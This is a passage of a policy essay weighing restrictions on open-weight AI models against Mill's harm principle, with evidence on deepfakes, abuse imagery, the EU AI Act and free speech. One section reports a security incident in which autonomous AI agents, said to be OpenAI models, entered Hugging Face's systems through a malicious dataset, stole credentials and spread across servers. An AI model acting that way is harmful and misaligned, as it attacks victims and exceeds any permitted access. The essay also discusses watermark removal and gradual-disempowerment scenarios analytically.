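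All of these tools depend on open weights, since nobody can download and modify a closed model. The study does not show how many images people made with them, because one download could lead to thousands of images or to none, and the researchers could not see what happened on users' own machines. Some variants may also have had no sexual purpose. Makers tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants "sexy" and only 46 "nsfw" (not safe for work), but Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people, so makers had a reason to hide what their variants were for. Hawkins and colleagues mainly want the hosting sites to enforce their rules, for example by demanding evidence of consent and banning the most active uploaders, one of whom had posted 975 variants. These measures would leave the original weights public.

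Two image generators released in 2022 allow a rough comparison between closed and open release. OpenAI launched DALL-E 2 in April and kept it on its own servers, where it filtered the training data, blocked some prompts and suspended users for misuse. Researchers later got some sexual images out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make such images of particular people. Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights in August with a filter that users could switch off, and communities devoted to sexual deepfakes formed within months. Stability AI had also taken less care over its training data, so the open weights may not fully explain the difference.

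Stable Diffusion's later history helps to separate the two causes. Stability AI trained the first versions on barely filtered web material, including pornography. It filtered out adult content for version 2.0, released in November 2022, and users complained that the model was no good for sexual images. The company appears to have gone back to training on such content for SDXL, released in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for three sexual terms and got at least 179,345 results for the first versions, 128 for version 2 and at least 300,000 for SDXL. Other differences between the models may account for part of the gap. But Stability AI published the weights every time, so openness alone cannot explain why people made so few sexual images with version 2. Kamachee and colleagues therefore blame developers who publish capable models without filtering the training data or adding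 other safeguards, and the sites that distribute the results, but do not object to open weights as such.

In autumn 2025, the same researchers counted how often ten open-weight video model families, each with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month, appeared in searches of several websites. Alibaba's Wan 2.x made up 40% of the results in sexual forums on Reddit but 16% in general ones. These percentages are shares among open models only, and they cover sexual content of every kind, including videos of people who do not exist. The researchers also searched for Grok Imagine, a closed service from Elon Musk's company xAI that, unusually, allows sexual video. It accounted for 12.7% of the discussions in the sexual forums.

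A few weeks later, in late December 2025, people used Grok's image editor to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. It produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour. A closed service with weak controls can therefore cause the same harm quickly, but xAI, unlike Alibaba with Wan, can restrict its model for all users at once.

Open models have a clearer role in AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, the British charity that tracks such material, identified 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, compared with 13 the year before (*Harm without limits*, 2026). The foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the total for images and videos together rose by only 14%, to 8,029. The number of still images therefore fell, which fits the analysts' impression that some offenders had moved from images to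 video. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) then reports 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in the whole of 2025.

The Internet Watch Foundation calls open-source systems "the tool of choice" for these offenders. Its analysts have seen members of dark-web forums advise each other against cloud services such as Grok Imagine, because the company might trace users, and some forums ban anyone who tries them. This is good evidence of what offenders prefer, but it doesn't give a percentage. The charity is more cautious about the surge in video. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, part of its report on 2025, says that new open-source video models "may also have contributed" and that the count depends partly on where analysts look.

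The charity asks for safe design and for testing before release. It does not demand an end to open release, although a developer whose model failed such a test might have to keep the weights private. In a poll the charity published in March 2026, 82% of UK adults said the government must ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design.

Some of the damage reaches people whom nobody has depicted. The Internet Watch Foundation cites a 2024 Girlguiding survey in which 59% of girls and young women aged 11 to 21 were worried that someone might use AI to fake images of them or impersonate them. This worry is a fully diffuse harm, but it is hard to trace to open weights. In the first half of 2026, children in the UK made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. But CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise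 in the UK* (2026) explains that these may come from AI, "nudifying" apps or other image editing.

Supporters of restriction have a much weaker case on fraud than on deepfakes, even though fraud should be an even better example of harm that consists of many small losses. Seger and colleagues mention scams that convince victims they are talking to a friend or relative, and Harris points out that a private copy of a model lets a criminal produce unlimited personalised messages. But the victim of such a call can seldom tell which model produced it, and a model on the criminal's own computer leaves no record with any company, so it is hard to know how often fraudsters use open weights.

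### Damage to what everyone shares

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm from AI. One of its examples is a biased face-recognition system that leads to discrimination against people of colour. A person the system wrongly singles out suffers individual harm. The collective harm is the sum of these harms to everyone in the group. The societal harm is damage to an interest shared by all citizens, including those the system never scans, in living in a society that treats people equally.

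The same distinction fits forged evidence. Harris describes a fake recording in which a candidate in Slovakia's very close 2023 election seemed to discuss buying votes. The candidate, who went on to lose, suffered an individual harm, and the voters who believed the recording suffered a collective one. If forgeries become common, even people who never hear one lose something, because a politician recorded taking a bribe can claim that the recording is fake. Whether damage to a shared interest, such as being able to trust recordings, counts as harm in Mill's sense is a separate question.

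Smuha explains why individual lawsuits do little to protect such interests. People often do not know that an AI system has affected them. Even if they know, their loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit, and some will have consented to the practice in return for a service without considering its effect on others. The damage also tends to appear late and to come from repeated use rather than any single use. Open weights make these problems worse because much of the use takes place on private computers.

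European environmental law deals with a similar problem. One factory's smoke may do little noticeable damage, its effects may take years to appear, and some of the people it harms live in another country or have not been born yet. Lawmakers therefore stopped relying on victims to sue. They required an environmental assessment, open to public comment, before the authorities approve a large project. They also set up a European agency to publish independent information, and gave members of the public the right to challenge unlawful decisions without proving a personal loss. Smuha recommends similar measures for AI systems that could damage equality, democracy or the rule of law.

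Smuha was thinking mainly of organisations that build or use AI systems, such as a public authority that wants software to help it make decisions. If legislators extended her proposals to open weights, a developer would have to publish an assessment of the likely effects on society and answer objections before release. This would slow publication without forbidding it. The comparison with pollution suits open weights well in that developers no longer control a model once they publish it, just as a factory no longer controls a chemical once it is in a river. But Smuha accepts that an oil spill is much easier to see and measure than damage to the rule of law. She suggests breaking interests like the rule of law down into indicators, as existing indexes do. Environmental regulators can set a limit for a pollutant because they can test the water, but it is much harder to say what a regulator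 would test to measure trust in evidence.

It is also hard to say how much of the damage to trust comes from open weights. According to Kamachee and colleagues, closed video generators such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo approach broadcast quality. A convincing fake can damage viewers' trust whichever kind of model made it. A company can limit and mark what its own service produces, but Harris warns that people can use open models to remove such marks automatically and on a large scale. Open weights may therefore weaken this protection. The argument is plausible but rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

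### A gradual loss of human influence

Some researchers fear a much larger harm, that people will slowly lose their influence over the institutions they live under. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. About 60% of American economic output pays for labour, a share that has barely changed in over a century. If AI comes to do most work better and more cheaply, firms that keep human staff will lose to firms that do not. Workers will then have less to spend, so businesses will have less reason to make what workers want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to voters, while AI companies use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture.

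This could happen without an AI system rebelling or any single dramatic advance. In the milder version, people might stay rich through investments or state payments, while an economy that was booming by standard measures responded less and less to what they wanted. In the harsher version, people could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues add that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

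In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposes an "accumulative hypothesis": many smaller disruptions, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and job losses, could weaken institutions until a modest shock causes a collapse beyond repair. Most writers on existential risk from AI instead imagine a single decisive event. If Kasirzadeh is right, a regulator who considers only what each deepfake or scam does to its victims will underestimate the danger, because part of it lies in how such harms combine.

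Both accounts are forecasts based on reasoning about how societies work. Labour's steady share of the economy shows what people could lose, but it is not evidence that they have begun to lose it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress.

Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh are concerned with AI in general, so using their work to justify restricting open weights requires a further argument. One could argue that free models speed up the replacement of workers, and that a government that later wanted to slow this down could more easily give orders to a few hosting companies than to every firm with its own copy. But the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe also works through closed models, and a firm that could not download a model would often rent one. *Dimensional Characterization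 and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adds that a gradual loss of control has no single agent or defining event, so much of the work of managing it has to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs. Limits on publication act much earlier. A permanent loss of human influence would be far worse than the other harms, but it gives the least support to a rule aimed specifically at open weights.

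### Systemic risk in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already makes harm to society a ground for regulating large models. Under its definition of systemic risk, a regulator does not need to identify an individual victim. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. The Act's preamble mentions harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal or false content.

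The definition matters for open weights because the Act places fewer requirements on open models that do not meet it. In 2023, when the Act was still a draft, Harris feared that lobbyists would win exemptions for such models. The final text contains a limited exemption. Developers who publish the weights under a free licence, along with information about the model's architecture and use, need not prepare the technical documentation that the Act requires of others. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

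The exemption ends once a model counts as posing systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain its cybersecurity, as the developer of a closed model must. The Act does not ban publishing weights, but a developer that can control a risk only by hosting the model will struggle to meet these duties after publishing the weights.

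The Act presumes that a model is advanced enough to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add other models. Training the first versions of Stable Diffusion took a small fraction of that computing power. The threshold therefore misses some of the models whose widespread misuse is best documented, but covers the largest language models, whose diffuse harms are harder to prove. The Internet Watch Foundation complains that there is "currently no guarantee" that the risk of AI-made child abuse images will be treated urgently under the Act.

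Under the Act's timetable, the duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission can also require a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but that power is of little use once the model's weights have been published.

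## The case against restriction

Opponents of restriction made their most public case in the open letter NVIDIA published in July 2026. The letter is mainly about prosperity and security. Other writers have made the arguments from personal liberty and free speech, which the letter barely covers.

### Access, competition and control

The signatories compare open weights with open-source software. In the 1980s many people believed that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Open-source programs now support most of the internet, and the American military uses them. The signatories expect the same of open-weight models. A university or a start-up can build on an advanced model without training one from scratch or paying the highest prices for every routine task.

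The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American civil-liberties group, made the same comparison in comments to the US government. It cited a Harvard Business School estimate that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open-source programs did not exist (CDT, 2024). The estimate covers ordinary software, and CDT warned that open models might not bring all the same benefits. Advanced models are very expensive to train, so the supply of open ones depends on a few rich companies willing to give them away.

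The letter's other economic claims are about competition and control. The signatories argue that when many organisations can adapt the same model, developers, cloud companies and application makers all face more rivals, and prices fall. They add that customers who run a private copy keep their own data and cannot become locked into one provider. A downloaded model changes only when its user changes it, whereas businesses told CDT that frequent changes to hosted models and their terms of service made it hard to keep their own products stable.

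The developer of an open-weight model can charge more for the next version, but it cannot take back the copy that a firm already has. This partly answers the House committees' fear of dependence on Chinese models. However, the developer cannot take back a criminal's copy either. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues against restricting access but accepts that the benefits of open weights and the security risks are inseparable.

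Dario Amodei agreed with much of this in the reply that Anthropic published, accepting that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". The two sides therefore mostly agree on the benefits, but this does not settle the dispute. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a guide to deciding on releases, lists many of these benefits and adds that they cannot alone determine whether a developer should publish a particular model. Mill would count the loss of these benefits against a restriction.

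Both sides have money at stake. NVIDIA sells the chips that run AI models, so it gains when thousands of organisations run their own. The other signatories include Mistral, which develops open models, and Hugging Face, which distributes them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) records the suspicion that closed developers became secretive when their models became worth money. According to Dellinger's *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (2026), K3 had just arrived as a cheap rival to OpenAI's products when Dean Ball, a strategist at the company, wrote that open release makes AI "ungovernable". Ball added that he might accept open release at K3's level of risk. Amodei wrote that protecting American companies from competition had never been his goal. These interests are a good reason to check each company's factual claims, but a company can profit from a correct argument.

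### Attack and defence

The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models that are just as capable. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that if everyone relies on a few of them, one failure affects everybody. When a developer publishes a model, many teams can look for its flaws and develop safeguards.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published eight days before the letter, gives an example. It describes how autonomous AI agents entered the company's systems through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. To analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, the company's staff first tried commercial models, but safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight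 model from Zhipu, on their own machines. They finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, without sending the credentials in the logs outside the company.

Later reporting made the episode more embarrassing for closed developers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI models, including one not yet released, had carried out the attack, and that the models that refused to help were Anthropic's. An open model helped the victim find out what the closed models had done.

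The incident shows that defenders sometimes need a model that no outside company can switch off. It is weaker evidence that publishing models helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers have just as much use for a model that refuses nothing. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A closed developer could meet part of the need by giving approved security teams a version with fewer filters. But a small company under attack might not get approval in time, and it would still have to send sensitive logs to an outside company.

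Amodei thought it at least as likely that wide access would favour attackers, and his example of engineered viruses shows why. A software company can write a fix in days and send it to every customer over the internet, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and then given to people. The letter's argument is based on software, so it gives little reassurance about pathogens.

Even in software, whether attackers or defenders gain the advantage depends on who gets a capable model first. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). A large bank with access to the closed models can use those months to find and repair its weaknesses, but a small hospital without access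 gets the open model on the same day as its would-be attackers. Amodei wants tests before release to settle who would benefit, which is reasonable because the answer may vary by model and by kind of attack.

### "Real and demonstrated harms"

The letter lists "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" among the things that openness allows, alongside benchmarks and adversarial testing. Its signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" that would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas. Together, the two passages suggest that the law should wait until open models have done harm.

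Mill accepted probable damage as a possible ground for interference, so he did not ask legislators to wait until damage had occurred. Anyone who wants his support against restriction therefore needs to demand something more moderate than waiting for actual damage.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that the law should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when evidence gives reasonable confidence of a serious risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. It would also accept requiring leading developers to obtain an outside evaluation before release and explain their decision. Like Mill, it puts the burden of proof on those who want a restriction. Its claim in August 2025 that even the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages is harder to believe after the South Korean bank breaches a year later.

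### Who loses when weights are withheld

Anyone who follows Mill has to count what a restriction takes from users who harm nobody. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, late 2026), Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, describes a dissident planning a protest on her laptop. If she asks a hosted model for help, the company can read her questions, a government can demand them and a spy can steal them. A model running on her own computer sends nothing to anyone. Gladstein adds that closed services generally require a card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people.

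Gladstein has seen activists use AI to build apps for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for communicating when the internet goes down. He argues that authoritarian governments already use AI for surveillance and censorship, so their opponents need it too. Secret police can download an open model as easily as dissidents can, but a ban on publication would do little to stop the police. Amodei similarly wrote that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for an army and a security ministry.

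This is a strong argument on Mill's terms, because the dissident may go to prison if her plans leak and has few safe alternatives. But it applies mainly to small models. Gladstein concedes that local AI is at an early stage and that the models a phone can run are too weak for the assistants activists need. The dissident would have to use someone else's server to run a model as large as K3, and would have to trust its owner. A rule that covered only the largest models would hinder her little today, though it would hinder her more if later models of the same ability fitted on a laptop.

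Restriction would also limit researchers. With the weights, they can study what happens inside a model and retrain it to see how its behaviour changes. Through a hosted service, they usually see only the model's answers. A company could give selected researchers fuller access, but it would then choose who may examine its product.

Small firms often build on free models because they cannot afford to train their own, and CDT warned that restrictions could hurt these firms more than their larger competitors. By August 2025, according to AI Frontiers, developers had shared more than 160,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama models. The figures show how much people experiment, though some variants will be useless and others will exist only to remove safeguards.

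The loss may be greatest in countries that have few of the chips needed for AI. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research that found large public cloud centres in only 39 countries. China and the United States together had 49 cloud regions with suitable chips, and the rest of the world had 52. A ministry in a country with no such region can run a small downloaded model on ordinary servers or send its citizens' data abroad. If the US or Chinese government stopped its developers from publishing model weights, it would remove the first option for people who have no vote in either country.

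### Concentrated power as a rival harm

Opponents of restriction can argue that the concentration of AI in a few companies or governments is also a diffuse, gradual and anticipated harm. It is diffuse because every user loses a little choice and bargaining power, but nobody loses enough to sue. It would grow as more businesses and public services came to rely on the same providers, and most of it has yet to happen. A legislator who counts the slow decline of public trust as a reason for restriction should also take this harm into account.

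CDT described two forms the harm could take. If most employers screened job applicants with the same model, a person it wrongly rejected would be turned down by all of them. And if most people got their information through a handful of models, the companies that owned those models would decide which facts and opinions people saw. AI Frontiers calls the result "digital feudalism", in which workers and small businesses have to rent essential tools from a few large firms.

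When governments were first discussing licences for advanced models, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that a full model is far more powerful than any restricted service based on it. Licensing would therefore give the staff of a few companies full access to models that everyone else could use only in restricted form. He warned that people who wanted power would try to get jobs at those companies or on the licensing board, which might become the most powerful group in the world.

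Howard also warned that the effects of such a law might be impossible to undo. This is the best reply to the argument that a ban, unlike the release of a model, can be reversed. Repealing the law would not easily revive competitors that had closed in the meantime, and the companies that gained from the law would have more money to defend it. In 2023, a paper by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues urged developers to hold back some highly capable models. Yet in October 2026 she said that preventing a mass concentration of power was the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

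Mill thought a similar danger from the state was important enough to end On Liberty with it. When a government wants to do something for people that they could do for themselves, he thought the strongest objection was "the great evil of adding unnecessarily to its power". Each new function makes more people look to the government for what they hope for or fear, and turns the ambitious into its hangers-on. Mill imagined a country where the roads, railways, banks, large companies, universities and charities were all branches of the government. He thought that even with a free press and an elected legislature, such a country would be free only in name. This harm is diffuse and gradual, because nobody loses their liberty when the state takes over one railway.

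The passage does not fit AI exactly. Mill said these cases were not, strictly, about liberty, because the government was offering help rather than restraining anyone. A licensing office for model weights would restrain people. Mill also feared that the state would absorb independent companies, whereas the letter's signatories fear the companies themselves. Both fears apply if AI companies need the government's permission to release their products and try to please the government to get it.

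Mill's word "unnecessarily" also allows for powers that a government needs. He wanted "the greatest dissemination of power consistent with efficiency", and a central body to gather information and share it widely. A public institute that tested models and published its results would suit this ideal better than an office that decided who could publish models.

Both sides appeal to diffuse harms, but they use them differently, and the difference favours openness. Supporters of restriction need a diffuse harm to justify coercing a publisher, and Mill put the burden of proof on them. Their opponents cite concentrated power as a drawback of that coercion, which a legislator may weigh even if it falls short of a definite risk. Someone can therefore doubt that a decline in public trust justifies a ban and still consistently count concentrated power against the ban. The burden would shift to the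 opponents if they wanted to force closed companies to publish their weights, since they would then be using a diffuse harm to justify coercion.

The signatories want protections tied to demonstrated harms, but their own warning that a few providers will dominate is largely a prediction, so it deserves only as much weight as the evidence supports.

Open weights may also have only a limited effect in preventing concentration. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) points out that influence stays with a small group even when models are open, because few others have enough computing power and because the developers decide what to release and which values to build in. Most of the capable open models come from a handful of Chinese companies. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, complains that both the industry letter and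 the letter in which AI companies' employees asked for slower development leave corporate power in place. In October 2026, with no American or Chinese ban on publication, the top eight models on one prominent leaderboard were all closed.

Even so, the open models were only a few months behind. Customers who dislike a closed company's prices or rules can switch to something nearly as good, so open weights probably limit the power of the leading companies without ending it. A ban on all open models would remove that limit, while a rule that delayed a few dangerous ones for several months would leave most of it in place. The argument from concentration is therefore much stronger against a ban than against a delay.

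### Whether weights are expression

If publishing weights expressed an opinion, a publisher could claim the near-absolute protection that Mill gave to opinions. In *Code is speech, and speech is free* (2023), Zuzanna Warso of the European think tank Open Future argues that a model contains patterns and knowledge from its training data, so people who share it are communicating ideas. She compares a published model to a book on how to set up a biology laboratory. A reader might make something dangerous in the laboratory, but that would not justify banning the book. She accepts that the freedom is not absolute, and asks that any limits be proportionate and based on evidence, not speculation.

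The book and the model differ in an important way, because a reader has to understand the book's instructions and carry them out, whereas a computer can run the model for someone who understands nothing about it. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, observes that even a skilled engineer cannot read weights as one reads a program's source code. People use them to make machines do things. Rozenshtein borrows the example of a padlock from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to teach them how it works, but this does not make padlocks speech.

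In *Is John Stuart Mill's On Liberty Obsolete?*, the legal scholar Vincent Blasi (2024) notes that Mill gave absolute protection to "thought and discussion" but not to every kind of communication, which is narrower protection than many readers assume. Mill argued that a silenced opinion may be true, or partly true, and that even a true opinion becomes a prejudice and loses its meaning if nobody contests it. These arguments work only for statements that can be true or false. A model's weights are a file of numbers, which nobody can contest in this way, though people can contest a paper about how the model works. On Blasi's reading, communication outside thought and discussion falls under Mill's general principle of liberty, which protects it case by case.

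Mill's best-known example seems at first to support developers who publish model weights. He wrote that people should be free to say in the press that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law may punish someone who says it to an excited mob outside a corn dealer's house. A developer who posts weights online seems more like someone writing in the press than someone addressing the mob. The weights are available to everyone, the developer urges nobody to commit a crime, and any attack comes later, after someone else decides to carry it out.

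Blasi's explanation of the example removes much of this reassurance. He argues that Mill protected the newspaper because it was contributing to a discussion, while the speaker was instigating an attack. Mill did not ask which did more harm, and he ignored the newspaper's much larger audience. If Blasi is right, distance from the mob does not protect someone who publishes weights that are not part of a discussion. One could object that Mill attributed the difference to circumstances, which also affect how likely an attack is. But the example explains when an opinion loses its immunity, so it applies to weights only if they have that immunity to begin with.

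American law has been moving in a similar direction, though it is not settled. In February 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against Defense Distributed, a company that distributed files for 3D-printed guns. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote for the court that the constitutional right to free speech covers some computer code but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The company had not given the court enough facts to determine which kind of code its files contained. In August Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something needs any further sign of expression to be protected as speech.

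That case was about guns, but legal writers have reached similar conclusions about AI. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and not its weights, and Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, classify distributing weights as conduct. Lawfare, which published Rozenshtein's article, has also published the opposite view, that laws aimed at large language models regulate "pure speech" and must pass the courts' strictest test. TechFreedom, an American think tank, relies instead on the public's right to receive what AI systems write, an argument that applies equally to closed models.

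Rozenshtein allows some exceptions that Mill's readers should allow too. A law that stopped people from using a model at all could violate their own freedom of expression, just as a ban on a video game would, even though nobody reads the game's machine code. Somebody might also publish weights as a protest against regulation. A law that also forbade researchers to publish a paper on how they trained a dangerous model would suppress claims that other people could examine and dispute, so Mill's strongest protection would apply.

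## What counts as harm

If weights do not share the protection Mill gave to opinions, society may forbid their publication to prevent harm to others. But Mill never defined harm. He used "harm", "hurt", "damage", "evil" and "injury" without explaining how they differ, so readers must infer his meaning from his examples.

The definition of harm matters little for acute harms, because a bank robbery or an engineered virus harms people on anyone's definition, but it can decide disputes about diffuse and gradual ones. Suppose two legislators agree that open-weight models will make voters slightly worse at telling real recordings from forged ones. One counts any bad effect on other people as harm, and so thinks society may at least consider a restriction. The other thinks there is no harm unless somebody has been wronged, and cannot find anyone who has. They disagree about whether the law may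 even consider restricting published weights, although they agree on all the facts and forecasts.

### Wrongs, losses and consent

The best-known definition comes from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, who also coined the term "harm principle", as Jacobson (2000) points out. For Feinberg, a person suffers harm in the sense that matters to the law when someone else's wrongful conduct sets back that person's interests. Interests include health, a minimum income, tolerable surroundings and some freedom from interference. Conduct is wrongful if it has no justification or excuse and violates the victim's rights. A bakery that loses its customers to a better one has suffered a setback but not harm, because its competitor has not wronged it. If a friend breaks a promise to lend a traveller a car whose brakes would have failed on the way, the traveller has been wronged but not harmed, because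 the broken promise did not set back the traveller's interests.

This definition keeps the law out of ordinary rivalry and disappointment. It has some support in Mill, who wrote that people must not injure interests that ought to count as rights. But *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* argues that violating people's rights is only one way of harming them. Mill's remark about rights begins a list of duties, and the next is to bear a fair share of the work of defending society. The definition can also make the principle less useful, because a legislator who wants to know whether publishing weights is harmful must first find out whether it is wrong. Jacobson notes that many later writers credit Mill with a harm principle but leave out Feinberg's condition, so they treat any harm as a reason to interfere.

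Piers Norris Turner, a Mill scholar, argued in 2014 for a much broader reading, in which any bad consequence for other people counts as harm. The passage on competition supports him, since Mill treated even a losing candidate's disappointment as damage. On this reading, the principle mainly stops society from coercing people for their own good. Most other conduct falls within society's jurisdiction, but society should still leave it alone unless interfering would do more good than harm.

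Riley replied that this broad reading would turn Mill into an illiberal utilitarian, because displeasure at how other people live would count as harm. Mill rejected that idea, seeing "no parity" between a person's feeling for his own opinion and the feeling of someone offended that he holds it, any more than between a thief's desire to take a purse and the owner's desire to keep it. Counting conduct as harmful only if it causes more pain than pleasure overall would soften the broad reading. But, as The Victorian Web points out, Mill weighs the general welfare only after he has found harm, so he cannot have meant the weighing to define it.

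Few of the harms that people attribute to open weights consist of displeasure, so a supporter of restriction can stop counting displeasure as harm and keep the rest of the broad reading. McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi (2025), in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, offer a way to separate displeasure from harm by distinguishing people's needs from their attitudes. For example, voters need to find out where to vote, while someone who dislikes machine-written novels merely has an attitude towards them.

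Saunders (2016), in *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle*, treats harm as any setback to a person's interests, wrongful or not, and argues that society may interfere only to prevent harm to which the victim has not consented. His main evidence is Mill's example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. Mill allowed others to hold the man back long enough to warn him, although nobody else was in danger. This is awkward for a principle that covers only harm to others, but a principle based on consent explains it, because a man who does not know about the danger has not consented to it.

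Consent must be free, informed and given by someone capable of it. Saunders adds that society may need better evidence of consent when the possible harm is greater, but that anyone who wants to interfere must show that the consent is not genuine. Considering consent helps with some harms from open weights. The woman in a sexual deepfake has not agreed to it, but a company that chooses a downloaded model has agreed to the risks it knows about. Consent helps less with competition, since a bakery never agreed to have a rival. Saunders accepts that his version of the principle only settles which reasons society may consider, and that society must then weigh the harm against the loss of liberty.

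In 2010 the legal scholar Hamish Stewart doubted that any definition of harm could settle what the law may punish, because some serious wrongs may do no direct harm. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a man who enters a stranger's house, naps in the bed and leaves without a trace, so the owner never finds out. Defenders of the harm principle usually look for an indirect harm in such cases, such as the fear people would feel if the law allowed these visits. Stewart objects that if the fears of people who are not victims count as harm, the state can forbid almost anything that makes others anxious, which the principle was supposed to prevent. He concludes that people have some rights that do not depend on harm, and that criminal law needs both the idea of harm and the idea of such rights. Ripstein goes further in *Beyond the Harm Principle*, arguing that anyone who takes individual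 sovereignty seriously should give up the harm principle.

### Worse off than what?

A setback leaves someone worse off, but how much worse depends on what their situation is compared with. Suppose a translator earns $40,000 a year from an agency. The agency downloads an open-weight model and gives her less work, so her income falls to $25,000. If nobody had published the model, the agency would have rented a closed one at a higher price, and she would have earned $27,000. She has lost $15,000 compared with her earlier income, $2,000 compared with what she would have earned without the model's publication, and nothing compared with what she was entitled to, unless the agency broke a contract.

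None of these baselines works in every case. Folland (2022), in *The Harm Principle and the Nature of Harm*, discusses the standard counterexamples. If someone's pain was about to fade and another person prolongs it, the victim is no worse off than before but has plainly been harmed. Comparing the victim with the average person also fails, because a thief can harm a rich man and still leave him richer than most.

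Many philosophers therefore judge harm by comparing the victim's position with what it would otherwise have been. But in one of Folland's cases, a man robs a homeless woman while an accomplice stands ready to rob her if he does not. She would have lost her belongings anyway, so by this test the robber has not harmed her. By the same reasoning, two developers about to publish equally capable models could each say that criminals would have used the other's model, so their own release added no marginal risk.

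Folland thinks it absurd to say that a state has no justification for stopping a robber if the robber is the only one it can stop. That conclusion is less absurd for model weights. Stopping a robber deprives no innocent person of anything, but stopping a release deprives a hospital of a useful model. If another developer's model will cause the same damage anyway, the hospital may lose the model without the restriction protecting anyone. Marginal risk is therefore a good test of whether a restriction would achieve anything, even though it is a poor test of whether a developer has done harm.

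The same baseline also counts some failures to help as harm. A person who is not invited on a cruise is worse off than if they had been invited, and a hospital is worse off if a developer keeps its weights private. Few people would say that every closed developer harms every hospital. Immerman's *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account* avoids this result by asking whether the victim is worse off than if the other person had done nothing to them. On this account, a developer that merely keeps its model private does not harm the hospital, because it has done nothing to it.

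The legal philosopher Joseph Raz combined two baselines in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where one person harms another by making them worse off than they were, or than they are entitled to be. By this definition the robber harms the woman, because she has lost belongings that were hers. The person left at home from the cruise is not harmed, because they are no worse off than before and had no right to an invitation. But the second baseline requires somebody to decide what people are entitled to, and Raz accepted that harm gets its specific meaning only from a wider moral theory. A voter who comes of age after the news has become less trustworthy is no worse off than before, so she has been harmed only if she was entitled to better news.

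Holtug (2002), in *The harm principle*, examined many such definitions and concluded that none of them makes the principle plausible. Folland replies that this asks too much. People can use the idea of harm without a flawless theory of it, just as they can talk about knowledge or time, because they agree on the clear cases. Where they disagree about whether something is harmful, they often also disagree about whether the state may interfere, as one would expect if harm matters in the way Mill thought. Her reply is convincing for clear cases such as fraud, but it helps less with a decline in public trust, which people argue about because it is not a clear case.

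### When every side can claim harm

*The Collapse of the Harm Principle* (Harcourt, 1999) describes how people who wanted to restrict conduct once regarded as immoral began to argue that it was harmful. One of its examples is the November 1998 vote by fourteen Chicago neighbourhoods to close their bars and liquor stores. Residents could still drink at home, and Mayor Richard Daley said the vote was about home values, children and the elderly, not prohibition. Critics of pornography, street disorder and drug use had also stopped calling these things wicked and begun to list the damage they did.

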